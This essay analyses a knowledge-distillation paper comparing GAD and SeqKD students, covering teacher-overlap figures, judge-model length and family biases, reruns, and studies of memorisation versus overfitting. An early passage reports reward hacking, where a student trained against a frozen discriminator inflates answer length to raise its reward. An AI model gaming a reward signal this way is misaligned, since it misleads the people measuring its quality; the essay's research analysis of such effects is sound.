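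Ye and colleagues say that GAD keeps the original model's length distribution. That is roughly true of the 14-billion-parameter student on Vicuna, where its answers were 5% longer than before training. On LMSYS its answers were 36% longer, and all five GAD students wrote more there than before training.

Another experiment in the paper suggests a reason. The team trained a student on the teacher's answers for one epoch and froze it. They then trained a discriminator on the student's output for two epochs, froze that too, and used it as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The team calls this reward hacking, meaning the student's reward rose without the improvement it was supposed to measure. The fixed discriminator had evidently learned to give long answers high scores, even when they were far longer than the teacher's typical answers.

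GAD avoids this runaway growth because its discriminator keeps learning. Once the student's answers become too long, the discriminator can use their length to identify them and lower their scores. Still, GAD's answers settled well above the teacher's length, so some of the same pressure may have remained. The AI infrastructure company Baseten tried GAD on a smaller scale in February 2026. Baseten's *Distillation without the dark* describes limiting the student's answers during warmup to slightly more than the length of the longest teacher answer in the batch, so that the student couldn't score higher by padding. Answer length then stayed stable during adversarial training, although Baseten hadn't tested whether the limit was the reason.

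### The SeqKD student had much more practice at copying

The two students also differed in how much they trained on the teacher's text. For both methods, Ye and colleagues tried learning rates, which control the size of each update, between $1\times10^{-6}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$ and kept the one that worked best. The SeqKD student went through the teacher's answers three times at a rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, and the GAD student went through them once at $1\times10^{-6}$. Multiplying the number of passes by the learning rate gives a very crude measure of direct imitation, and by that measure the SeqKD student had fifteen times as much.

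That probably had some effect on overlap. The GAD student may have stayed closer to the way Qwen2.5 wrote before training. Ye and colleagues similarly attribute GAD's answer lengths partly to "the student's prior", meaning the habits the student started with. If so, the lower overlap would reflect less imitation, whether or not reinforcement learning teaches style better than fine-tuning does.

Tuning each method separately is a fair way to find out which produces the better student, but it is less suited to explaining why the students' wording differs. A better test of that would be a GAD run with its warmup at $5\times10^{-6}$, a setting the team used in other experiments with a different teacher, or a SeqKD run at $1\times10^{-6}$.

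The learning-rate search also provides slight evidence against the overfitting account. The higher rate gave better SeqKD results in every experiment, and it probably increased overlap too. If it did, the SeqKD students with more overlap also had better answers. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report overlap for those runs.

The two students in the figure may also come from different points in training. The team saved each model every 50 steps and picked the checkpoint with the highest judge score among those whose answers were of "acceptable" length, a limit the paper doesn't define. The paper also doesn't mention a separate set of prompts for making this choice. If the team used the test prompts, the reported scores are somewhat too high for both methods.

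### Comparisons the figure leaves out

The figure shows only the two trained students and none of the baselines from the previous section. Without the original Qwen2.5-14B for comparison, readers can't tell whether SeqKD and GAD both raised the overlap a great deal, with GAD raising it slightly less, or whether GAD hardly changed it.

The most informative addition would be the GAD student at the end of its warmup. If overlap fell during the adversarial epochs while the judge score rose, the student would have improved while using less of the teacher's phrasing, which would be good evidence for Ye and colleagues' claim. If overlap stayed level or rose, the gap in the figure would come mainly from SeqKD's additional epochs of imitation. The saved checkpoints should make this easy to check.

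A second GPT-5-Chat answer to each prompt would also help. If the SeqKD student's answers overlapped less with the teacher's than the teacher's two answers did with each other, "overfits" would be a strange description. If they overlapped more, the claim would fit much better, particularly if an unrelated model of similar quality scored far lower.

A different training method would also help, because GAD changes several things at once. It gives the student bad examples as well as good ones, uses text the student has just written, and scores whole answers instead of single tokens. The semi on-policy method of Chen and colleagues separates some of these changes, since it keeps the bad examples but needs no discriminator or fresh samples. Its judge scores were about as good as GAD's. If its overlap with the teacher were as high as SeqKD's, that would show that high overlap is compatible with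 good answers.

### The results on other prompts

The best evidence for overfitting is in the paper's main results rather than the overlap figure. On Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna, the Qwen students gained little from SeqKD or got worse. The table shows the change in judge score from before training to after SeqKD.

| Student | LMSYS | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | +1.7 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
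| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | +0.6 | −0.9 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | +3.6 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +2.8 | +1.1 | +0.3 | +0.8 |

Improving only on familiar prompts is typical of overfitting, and GAD beat SeqKD in all twenty comparisons using this teacher. Ye and colleagues can reasonably claim that SeqKD students learn something from the LMSYS data that doesn't transfer well, and that the overlap figure shows what it is.

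The second half of that reply is weaker, because the team measured overlap only on LMSYS, where SeqKD helped, and not on the three sets where it didn't. Something other than phrasing could be responsible, and length is again an obvious candidate. On Dolly, SeqKD shortened the largest student's answers from 202 tokens to 151, almost exactly the teacher's average, and its score fell most there.

This student also had little to gain from imitating its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. Before training, it already scored within 0.7 points of the teacher on Dolly and 0.3 on SelfInst, and slightly higher on Vicuna. The GAD student outscored the teacher on all four test sets, so a closer resemblance to the teacher can't fully explain its success.

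The smaller Qwen models provide better evidence for Ye and colleagues' claim. The 3-billion-parameter student started 4.7 points behind the teacher on Dolly, and after three epochs of SeqKD it was 0.3 points further behind. The change is small and has no error bar, but a student that far behind should have improved. There is no overlap figure for this student.

The Llama students, however, gained on every set. With Qwen2.5-14B as the teacher instead of GPT-5-Chat, SeqKD again improved both of them on Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. In one of those six cases, the smaller Llama on SelfInst, SeqKD also beat GAD, 47.6 to 47.3. Poor transfer to other prompts was therefore a problem for the Qwen students of GPT-5-Chat, and the paper contains no evidence that it affects SeqKD in general.

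## Whether closeness to the teacher tracks answer quality

The SeqKD student overlapped more with the teacher than the GAD student did, but its judge score was 1.5 points lower (50.6 against 52.1). The argument that the extra overlap didn't help depends on this gap, so the overlap figure is evidence against SeqKD only if the judge score is a sound measure of quality.

### What the judge score measures

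For each test prompt, GPT-4o first writes an answer of its own. It then reads this reference answer alongside the student's and rates both from 1 to 10, taking into account "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, and level of detail". Chen and colleagues, who adopted the procedure for their semi on-policy method, SODA, write out the formula. With $S_i$ for the student's rating on prompt $i$, $R_i$ for the reference's rating and $N$ for the number of prompts,

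$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S_i}{S_i+R_i}$$

A score of 50 therefore means parity with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's answer is rated 8, a student's answer scores 46.7 with a rating of 7, 50 with an 8, and 52.9 with a 9. On that assumption, the SeqKD student's average rating was about 8.2 and the GAD student's about 8.7, a gap of about half a point.

That difference is fairly large on this scale. The weakest student before training, the smaller Llama, scored 44.0 on LMSYS and GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7, a range of under 8 points. Ye and colleagues give no error bars, but a rough calculation suggests that luck in the choice of prompts can't explain the gap. Even if the difference between the two students varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a lot, the standard error over 500 prompts would be only 0.45. Over Vicuna's 80 prompts it would be 1.1,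 so the 1.9-point gap there is less secure.

It is less clear that GPT-4o can distinguish between strong models. It rated the largest Qwen student about level with GPT-5-Chat on Vicuna even before distillation, and above it on all four test sets after GAD. The student was trained to be indistinguishable from GPT-5-Chat, so it would be odd if that made it better than GPT-5-Chat at everything, although students sometimes outperform their teachers. The length of the student's answers may have raised its ratings.

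### Judges like longer answers

Most language models that act as judges prefer longer answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of news and other articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that answers to medical questions scored 0.59 higher on a rubric for each doubling in length, even after the researchers controlled for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the order of presentation.

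Longer answers may be better, so the more useful studies try to hold quality fixed. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, looked at pairs that human annotators had called a tie. When the judge picked a winner anyway, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of the judge in the distillation experiment, favored longer answers the most relative to people. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions and, separately, with truncated ones. Three judges tended to prefer the padded answers, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. All four nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. A judge can therefore reward both completeness and mere length, to a degree that depends on the model.

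Across the twenty comparisons of GAD with SeqKD that Ye and colleagues report, GAD's lead tends to be larger where its answers are longer relative to SeqKD's, with a correlation of about 0.54. At one end, the smaller Llama's GAD answers on LMSYS were 13% longer than its SeqKD answers and scored 0.5 points higher. At the other, the largest Qwen's GAD answers on Dolly were 74% longer and scored 2.2 points higher. A straight line fitted to the twenty comparisons predicts a lead of about 0.8 points at equal length, roughly half the actual average of 1.5.

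This estimate is crude because it extrapolates to a length ratio that none of the students had, the twenty comparisons aren't independent, and a student that changed more during adversarial training might have become both wordier and better. Still, it suggests that length accounts for a good part of GAD's lead, but probably not all of it.

### The judge and the teacher come from the same company

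Another concern is that GPT-4o and GPT-5-Chat are both OpenAI models. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that judges can favour students that learned from a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned a separate copy of a student on each set of answers, and then used the same three models as judges. Their bias score compares a judge's win rate for its own student with the average of two judges' win rates for that student, and expresses the excess as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, so the score is 20%.

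With Qwen2.5-14B as the student and the teacher itself as judge, the bias was 27.9% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 21.9% for Llama and Gemini, and only 1.7% for GPT-4o and Llama. Li and colleagues also count two models from one family as related, which is the case here, but they found that the bias is weaker when the relationship is more distant.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) isolated the family effect by using judges that never rated their own answers. Across four families of open models, answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Familiar wording seems to explain much of this effect. The geometric mean of the probabilities a judge gave to each token was about 0.50 for answers from its own family and about 0.25 for other answers. When the researchers controlled for this familiarity, the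 family effect shrank by 61%.

Some studies find little or no such effect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) controlled for question difficulty and real quality and found no significant family preference in any of three model families. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges on tasks involving images, found that GPT-4o favoured its own answers relatively little.

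If GPT-4o favors text that reads like OpenAI's, that bias would probably work against GAD. Both students learned from GPT-5-Chat, but the SeqKD student reproduced more of its wording. The bias should therefore have raised the SeqKD student's score more than the GAD student's, and the true quality gap would be larger than 1.5 points. The exception would be if GPT-4o responds mainly to layout and tone and the GAD student picked up more of those, which nobody has measured. The bias is a better reason to distrust the comparison between trained and untrained students than the comparison between SeqKD and GAD.

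### What human raters preferred

GPT-4o also influenced the result through the choice of checkpoints. Each run produced up to 48, and the one with the highest GPT-4o score was chosen partly for its quality and partly because its answers happened to fit GPT-4o's scoring biases. Both methods benefited from this selection, but a method benefits more when its output varies more between checkpoints, and adversarial training is known to be unstable.

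The human ratings are a useful check on these results, since people have no reason to prefer text from models related to GPT-4o. For three of the five students, annotators compared pairs of answers to the LMSYS test prompts. GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time in almost every matchup against SeqKD or the student before training. Winning exactly 50% and losing 30% would mean winning 62.5% of the pairs that weren't ties.

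So GAD's advantage isn't just a quirk of GPT-4o. But people like longer answers too. In Chang and colleagues' comparisons, they chose the longer answer about 65% of the time, close to that 62.5%. Ye and colleagues don't report how many annotators took part, how often they agreed, or how GAD did on pairs of similar length. If users do prefer fuller answers, a developer may be happy to provide them. In that case, the SeqKD student may have lost because it copied the teacher's brevity, so it would be wrong to conclude that copying the teacher's phrasing was the cause.

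### Retraining the students and changing the judge

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues at Meta published the most useful check so far. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B again with both methods, using the GPT-5-Chat answers that the original team had released, and had three other models judge the results. They used both methods as baselines for their own, so they had no obvious reason to favour either. The table gives average scores over the four test sets.

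| Student | Judge | Before training | SeqKD | GAD | GAD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 1.7 |

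GAD won 22 of the 24 individual comparisons. The exceptions were Dolly and Vicuna for the Qwen student, where Qwen3.5-27B scored SeqKD higher by 0.2 and 0.4 points. These results therefore largely agree with the original on which method is better, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. With GPT-4o as judge, GAD's average lead was 1.65 points for the Qwen student and 1.0 for the Llama student. With both Qwen judges, that lead nearly disappeared for the Qwen student and was larger for the Llama student.

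The rerun also weakens the best evidence that SeqKD overfits, which was that Qwen students got worse on unfamiliar prompts. In the original experiment, SeqKD lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's Dolly score by 0.4 points. In the rerun, whether the score fell depended on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B recorded a drop of 0.7, but the other two judges recorded gains of 0.3 and 0.6 for the same answers. The 0.7 drop was the only case among the 24 comparisons in which SeqKD scored lower than the untrained student. The rerun didn't include the 14-billion-parameter student, which had the clearest losses, so it doesn't settle whether SeqKD overfits.

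Ma and colleagues didn't measure n-gram overlap, so their experiment doesn't retest the overlap finding. They also don't list answer lengths alongside the scores. Their experiment makes it more likely that GAD students give better answers than SeqKD students, but it provides no evidence on whether the SeqKD students' phrasing accounts for any difference.

### A student with more imitation and a higher score

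SODA indirectly makes that explanation look less likely. Chen and colleagues first fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers for three epochs at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, both the same as in the original SeqKD runs. Their batches are one-eighth the size, so the student gets about eight times as many updates. They then train it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own earlier ones.

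Despite imitating its teacher heavily, this student matched or beat the published GAD scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, so heavy imitation doesn't necessarily ruin a student. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, for instance, scored 51.8 on LMSYS, against 50.3 for GAD and 49.7 for SeqKD.

The comparison is imperfect. Chen and colleagues copied the SeqKD and GAD scores from the original paper, whose students sampled at a temperature of 0.8, while their own students always chose the most probable next token. That difference alone could shift scores by a point. The second stage of training might also have removed some of the phrasing the students had picked up from the teacher, but Chen and colleagues don't measure overlap.

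Chen and colleagues also tested a different small model's answers, in place of the student's own old ones, as examples of what to avoid. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen's score fell from 49.2 to 48.0. With deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini, it fell to 47.7. These results suggest that the improvement came from the student unlearning its own habits rather than the teacher's. SeqKD never shows a student its own mistakes, which could explain why it trails the other methods, even if copied wording plays no part.

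### Problems with checkable answers

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so no judge is needed. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, come closest to testing whether overlap with the teacher tracks answer quality in this setting. They distilled Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 students of up to 7 billion parameters with SeqKD and two methods that use the teacher's probabilities. They measured each student's "fidelity" as the BLEU overlap between its written reasoning and the teacher's, and checked whether students with higher fidelity performed better.

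A student's fidelity to its teacher mostly did not track its accuracy. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.25 to 0.01 on six sets of mathematics problems and from −0.13 to 0.30 on five sets of general instructions, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. Agreement with the teacher's final answers did not predict accuracy any better, and on two of the mathematics sets the students that agreed more with the teacher were significantly less accurate (correlations of −0.63 and −0.37).

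These correlations mix students of different sizes. Larger students were generally more accurate on mathematics and agreed less with the teacher, which could hide a benefit of imitation within any one student. Distillation did raise both fidelity and accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The study is good evidence that one can't rank students by how closely they resemble the teacher, but it doesn't show that making a given student resemble its teacher more closely would harm it.

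*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, by Hong and colleagues, follows individual students through training instead. In its method, Rubric-based On-Policy Distillation (ROPD), the teacher compares four of its own solutions with eight of the student's attempts and writes a list of criteria, such as "No hallucinated numerical claims or guessed answers." A model then checks each attempt against the list, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the attempt meets. The instructions for writing the criteria forbid rewarding a teacher's wording or style.

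The team compared ROPD with a white-box method that trains the student to match the teacher's token probabilities. The student was Qwen3-4B and the teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because the teacher is an open model, the team could compute the probability it assigned to each of the student's solutions. For 30 problems from a 2024 competition, they collected 3,120 solutions from various stages of training and asked which signals distinguished right solutions from wrong ones.

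They report the answer as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two correct solutions score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct solution scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A useless signal gets 0.5, and an AUC below 0.5 means that wrong solutions tend to score higher.

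| Student | Correct solutions | AUC, rubric | AUC, teacher's likelihood | AUC, overlap with teacher's top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Trained to match the teacher's probabilities | 38% | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Trained with ROPD | 55% | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline figures, 0.90 for the rubric and 0.35 for the teacher's likelihood, both come from the last row. Among ROPD's own solutions, the teacher assigned the wrong one a higher probability in about 65% of pairs. Pooling solutions from different stages of training probably explains some of this. Later in training, the student was more accurate but the teacher assigned its text a lower probability, so a late correct solution would often score below an early wrong one even if likelihood was a fair guide to correctness at each stage. But the mismatch also appears among attempts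 at the same problem, where 60% of solutions were above the group's average on either likelihood or correctness and below it on the other.

The teacher solved 76% of these problems itself, and the rubrics draw on its solutions, so a rubric often amounts to a partial answer key. This makes the rubric's high AUC less surprising.

GAD did poorly on this kind of task. With GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2024 problems from 24.2% to 27.5%, and on three other competitions by 2.4 to 7.0 points. Having the teacher give each attempt an overall score raised accuracy on the 2024 problems to 62.5%, and ROPD raised it to 65.0%. Hong and colleagues suggest that the discriminator could distinguish this student's answers from the teacher's so easily that its scores barely differed between attempts. They ran GAD as a baseline and may not have tuned it carefully. Even so,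 rewarding resemblance to the teacher, including any "global" resemblance, worked much less well than rewarding the quality of the solution.

### When likeness and quality part

After its first 50 training steps, the ROPD student kept getting more accurate while moving away from its teacher. Its overlap with the teacher's 24 most probable tokens rose from 0.9986 to 0.9996 during those steps, then slipped to 0.9994 as accuracy climbed from 44% to 63%. These overlap changes are tiny, so the teacher's likelihood is a clearer measure. The average probability per token (again a geometric mean) was 0.66 before training, 0.72 after 50 steps and 0.65 at the end. By that measure, the finished student was no more like its teacher than at the start, though it solved nearly three times as many problems.

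Both measures differ from n-gram F1, which compares the student's text with one particular answer. A student could choose only tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability and still share hardly any four-word phrases with the teacher's answer. The general pattern may still carry over to n-gram F1. Before training, the student's solutions that looked more like the teacher's were more often right, probably because the student had yet to learn basics such as how to set out a solution and carry it through. Once it had learned them, the remaining differences were largely stylistic, and resemblance no longer predicted correctness.

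The same account fits the chat experiments. The two Llamas gained the most from SeqKD on LMSYS, and one of them started further behind the teacher than any other student. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the only student with an overlap figure, had the least to gain from copying more of the teacher's wording. In a weaker student, higher overlap might well have come with better answers.

Even when answer quality doesn't track closeness to the teacher, that doesn't necessarily mean the closeness made the answers worse. The ROPD student became less similar to its teacher because its reward didn't depend on phrasing, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the old phrasing had limited its performance. To show harm, an experiment would have to vary how much of the teacher's wording a student uses, keep the content and length of its answers the same, and test whether the answers improve.

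## Memorising, overfitting and imitating are different things

Ye and colleagues' overlap figure measures imitation, meaning that a student carries the teacher's wording over to new prompts. It compares the students with the teacher on 500 prompts that neither student had trained on, so the students had no memorised answers to recite. Ye and colleagues headed the result "SeqKD Overfits to Local Patterns", and in the text below it they took the result as a sign that supervised fine-tuning memorises. Overfitting and memorising are different faults, and the figure doesn't test for either.

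A student that recites its training texts can leak private or copyrighted material. An overfitted student needs less training or more varied data. A student that imitates its teacher is doing what its developers trained it to do, which is a problem only if the teacher's wording makes the answers worse.

### A test for each

Verbatim memorisation means reproducing a specific training text when prompted with its beginning. The usual test, described in *FictionalQA* (2025), splits a training text into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether it produces the suffix exactly. For a SeqKD student, the training text is a teacher's answer. A tester could, for example, give the student the prompt and the first 50 tokens of that answer, then check whether the student's next 50 tokens match the teacher's.

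Predictable text can pass this test without any memorising. A model that has never seen a particular calendar can still continue "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". A stricter measure, counterfactual memorisation, compares models that trained on a text with models that didn't. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition, which in slightly simplified notation is

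$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\left[L(A(S), x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\left[L(A(S'), x)\right]$$

Here $A(S)$ is the model that results from training on the set $S$, and $L$ measures how accurately that model predicts the text $x$. The first average is over many random training sets that contain $x$, and the second is over many that don't. If models trained on a text give its words an average probability of 0.90, and models trained without it give them 0.85, the score is only 0.05. The drawback is that computing the score requires training many models.

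A model overfits when it fits features of its training data in a way that makes it worse on new cases. To test for this, one follows a single model through training and tracks its loss on the training answers and on answers to new prompts. If the loss on new prompts starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, the model has begun to overfit. A falling judge score on new prompts would also work as a test, and is closer to what users care about. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work showing that language models can memorise data without overfitting. For example, a model could recite a few thousand texts and still be improving on everything else.

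A student that imitates its teacher overlaps with it more on new prompts than it did before training. This doesn't require memorised text, since according to *FictionalQA*, models very often learn a style without memorising any document written in it. A student that opens every reply with a phrase its teacher often uses has learned a habit that generalises to new prompts.

Ye and colleagues may have meant habits of this kind when they wrote of memorising "local lexical patterns". If so, the disagreement is mostly about the word "memorising", and the figure supports their claim as far as a comparison of two students can. But saying that a student "overfits" would still require separate evidence that the habits do harm.

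### Comparing training prompts with new ones

A cheap way to look for memorisation would be to run the same students on some of their training prompts and calculate

$$\text{gap} = F_1(\text{training prompts}) - F_1(\text{new prompts})$$

Suppose the SeqKD student had a pair F1 of 0.24 on new prompts. The same score on training prompts would mean that it had learned only the teacher's usual phrasing. A score of 0.40 on training prompts would mean that it had also memorised particular answers.

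The team already has the teacher's answers to all 200,000 training prompts, and the test prompts come from the same collection, so the two sets should be about equally hard. The comparison also avoids most of the trouble with length, because each student is compared with itself and probably writes answers of similar length on both sets. But people often ask chatbots nearly the same question, so some of the "new" prompts may closely resemble training prompts, which could hide a real gap.

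A large gap would show memorisation, but not necessarily overfitting, in which results on new prompts get worse with further training. To check for overfitting, the team could score the checkpoints it saved every 50 steps and see whether the SeqKD student peaked early and then declined.

*From Teacher to Student* (Singh, 2025) makes the training-versus-test comparison on a small scale. The teacher was a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions and human-written answers from the Dolly dataset. The table shows results for students with 760 million parameters. ROUGE-2 measures word-pair overlap with the human answers, and the last column gives the share of sampled training answers that the student reproduced verbatim.

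| Training method | ROUGE-2, training prompts | ROUGE-2, new prompts | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the human answers | 0.70 | 0.12 | 52% |
| Word-level distillation | 0.71 | 0.16 | 47% |
| SeqKD | 0.60 | 0.14 | 32% |
| MiniLLM, partly on the student's own text | 0.39 | 0.16 | 9% |

The four students look almost the same on new prompts but differ widely on training prompts, where one of them can recite half of its training answers. Overlap scores on new prompts, the only kind in the GAD paper, would not have revealed this difference.

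These numbers support only limited conclusions. The reference answers are the original human ones, which the SeqKD student saw only where the teacher reproduced them, so the SeqKD row doesn't measure copying of the teacher's own phrases. Memorisation this heavy also suggests the models trained many times on a small dataset. Some of the figures look wrong too. For the 340-million-parameter SFT student, for example, the overlap in word pairs (0.80) is higher than the overlap in single words (0.72), which is close to impossible. Still, SFT probably does cause more memorisation than SeqKD, since the difference appears at all three student sizes.

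### Memorisation passed from teacher to student

Two larger studies tested SeqKD students for verbatim memorisation, and at first sight they contradict each other.

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, used five language pairs, with 12 to 48 million sentence pairs for each. They trained the teacher on the original translations and the student on the teacher's translations of the same sentences. They also trained a baseline model of the student's size on the original translations, to show what the student would have memorised without distillation.

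The students reproduced more of the original translations than the baselines did, but the relative increase was small, averaging 3.4%. For English to German, the teacher reproduced 12.75% of the training translations exactly, the student 11.12% and the baseline 10.65%.

The increase in extractive memorisation was much larger, at 57%. An example is extractively memorised if the model produces the complete translation from at most three quarters of the source sentence. One student, given only the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago national team", produced "Trinidad and Tobago national football team", although the word for football was in the part it was not given. Such cases are rare. For English to German, there were about 22,000 for the student and 12,000 for the baseline, out of 48 million sentence pairs.

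Students also hallucinated more. They produced 31% more translations that kept repeating the same two words, although the increase varied a lot between language pairs and there was none for Polish to English.

The result is surprising because the students had seen so few of the original translations. The teacher had reproduced 18.4% of them on average, and the students saw only those, whereas the baseline trained on all of them.

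The students also memorised the teacher's own text, which is closer to what the 2025 claim is about. They reproduced 35.3% of the teacher's translations word for word, and 59% of their extractively memorised examples came from the teacher's text rather than the original. But the 35.3% overstates the memorising, because many short sentences have one obvious translation, which a competent student would often produce without having seen the teacher's. Dankers and Raunak don't report how often the students matched the teacher on new sentences, which would show how much of the figure is ordinary agreement.

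The students memorised more without overfitting. They translated the test sentences better than the baselines for all five language pairs (for English to German, a BLEU of 32.5 against 30.2). That might account for the 3.4%, because a better translator will match more human translations. Skill is a less likely explanation for the extractive cases, where the model is given only part of the sentence. The memorisation result also depends on how the teacher's translations are produced. The main experiments used greedy decoding. When Dankers and Raunak used beam search instead, the students for one of the two language pairs they tried memorised slightly less than the baseline.

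Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* that students memorised much less than baselines. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million web texts from the FineWeb collection. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student to match the teacher's probabilities on those texts, and a baseline of the same size on the texts alone. For a third small model, a SeqKD student, the teacher read the first 50 tokens of each text and wrote the next 206 with greedy decoding. They measured memorisation with the 50-token test described above.

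| Model | Memorised | Memorised by the teacher but not the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% | 1,955 texts |
| Baseline | 0.17% | none, by definition |
| Student trained on probabilities | 0.07% | 18 texts |
| SeqKD student | 0.07% | 50 texts |

The teacher and the baseline had both also memorised about 90% of the texts that the SeqKD student memorised. Borkar and colleagues call such texts easy to memorise and found them unusually repetitive and predictable. The last column counts the texts that a student can only have got from its teacher. The SeqKD student inherited more than 2.7 times as many of these as the other student, and Borkar and colleagues conclude that SeqKD carries the greater risk. That is fair as a comparison, but the 50 texts the SeqKD student inherited are under 3% of the 1,955 it might have inherited, and 0.005% of the whole dataset.

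One study found more memorisation than in the baseline and the other found less than half as much, most likely because their students received different amounts of the original text. Both studies checked for the original text, which reaches a SeqKD student only where its teacher reproduces it. The translation teacher did so 18.4% of the time, while the Pythia teacher reproduced the 50 tokens in question for 0.33% of the texts, which is its own memorisation rate. The translation students therefore received a share of the original data more than fifty times as large. The Pythia teacher passed on roughly 3,300 original continuations, and its SeqKD student memorised about a fifth of them, so the student wasn't especially bad at memorising what it was trained on.

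The tests also differ. A translation model has all or most of the source sentence to guide it, and often needs to reproduce only a few words to count as a match. A language model tested on web text must reproduce 50 tokens in a row, even though the text could continue in many ways.

Borkar and colleagues argue that students memorise less than baselines because they avoid "forced memorization". A small model that trains on the text alone must assign high probability to each actual next word, even in passages it can't really predict, whereas a student that matches the teacher's probabilities can stay uncertain. This may well be true of that student, but it can't fully explain the result for the SeqKD student, which trained with the same cross-entropy loss as the baseline and still memorised less than half as much. A simpler explanation is that the SeqKD student rarely saw the original text.

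Borkar and colleagues didn't test whether their SeqKD student had memorised the teacher's own continuations, so it may have memorised much of the teacher's text despite the low rate of 0.07%. Exact matching can also miss a lot. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) estimate that string matching undercounts the fine-tuning data that models reproduce by at least a factor of ten, because trivial changes, such as different numbers in a multiple-choice question, prevent a match.

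A student's predictions can reveal some information about the teacher's training data even when the student never trains on the same prompts. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) gave teacher and student separate halves of a training set, then used the student's predictions to guess which texts had been in the teacher's half. All six distillation methods they tried leaked some of this information. In one model family, with false alarms limited to 1%, their attacks correctly identified 67% more of the teacher's texts from SeqKD students than from other students. They attribute this to the teacher's tendency to repeat its training data in the answers that the SeqKD student learns from.

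However, the student leaked more as Zhang and colleagues mixed more of its own text into the training data for a method that uses the teacher's probabilities. GAD trains its student without those probabilities, and no one has run either kind of test on a GAD student. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that on-policy training reduces memorisation.

### NEFTune made a similar argument in 2023

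The inference from lower overlap to less overfitting is older than GAD. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, improved supervised fine-tuning by adding random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. They drew each noise value evenly from between −1 and 1 and multiplied it by

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the length of each embedding, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The scaling keeps the total amount of noise roughly the same for short and long texts.

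"NEFTune: Noisy Embeddings Improve Instruction Finetuning" tested the effect of adding noise to the embeddings while fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on Alpaca. Alpaca is a set of instructions with answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, so this is a case of SeqKD. The noise raised the model's win rate from 29.8% to 64.7% on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003. Because text-davinci-003 is also the student's teacher, a perfect copy would win about half the time, so the improved student must owe some of its success to differing from its teacher.

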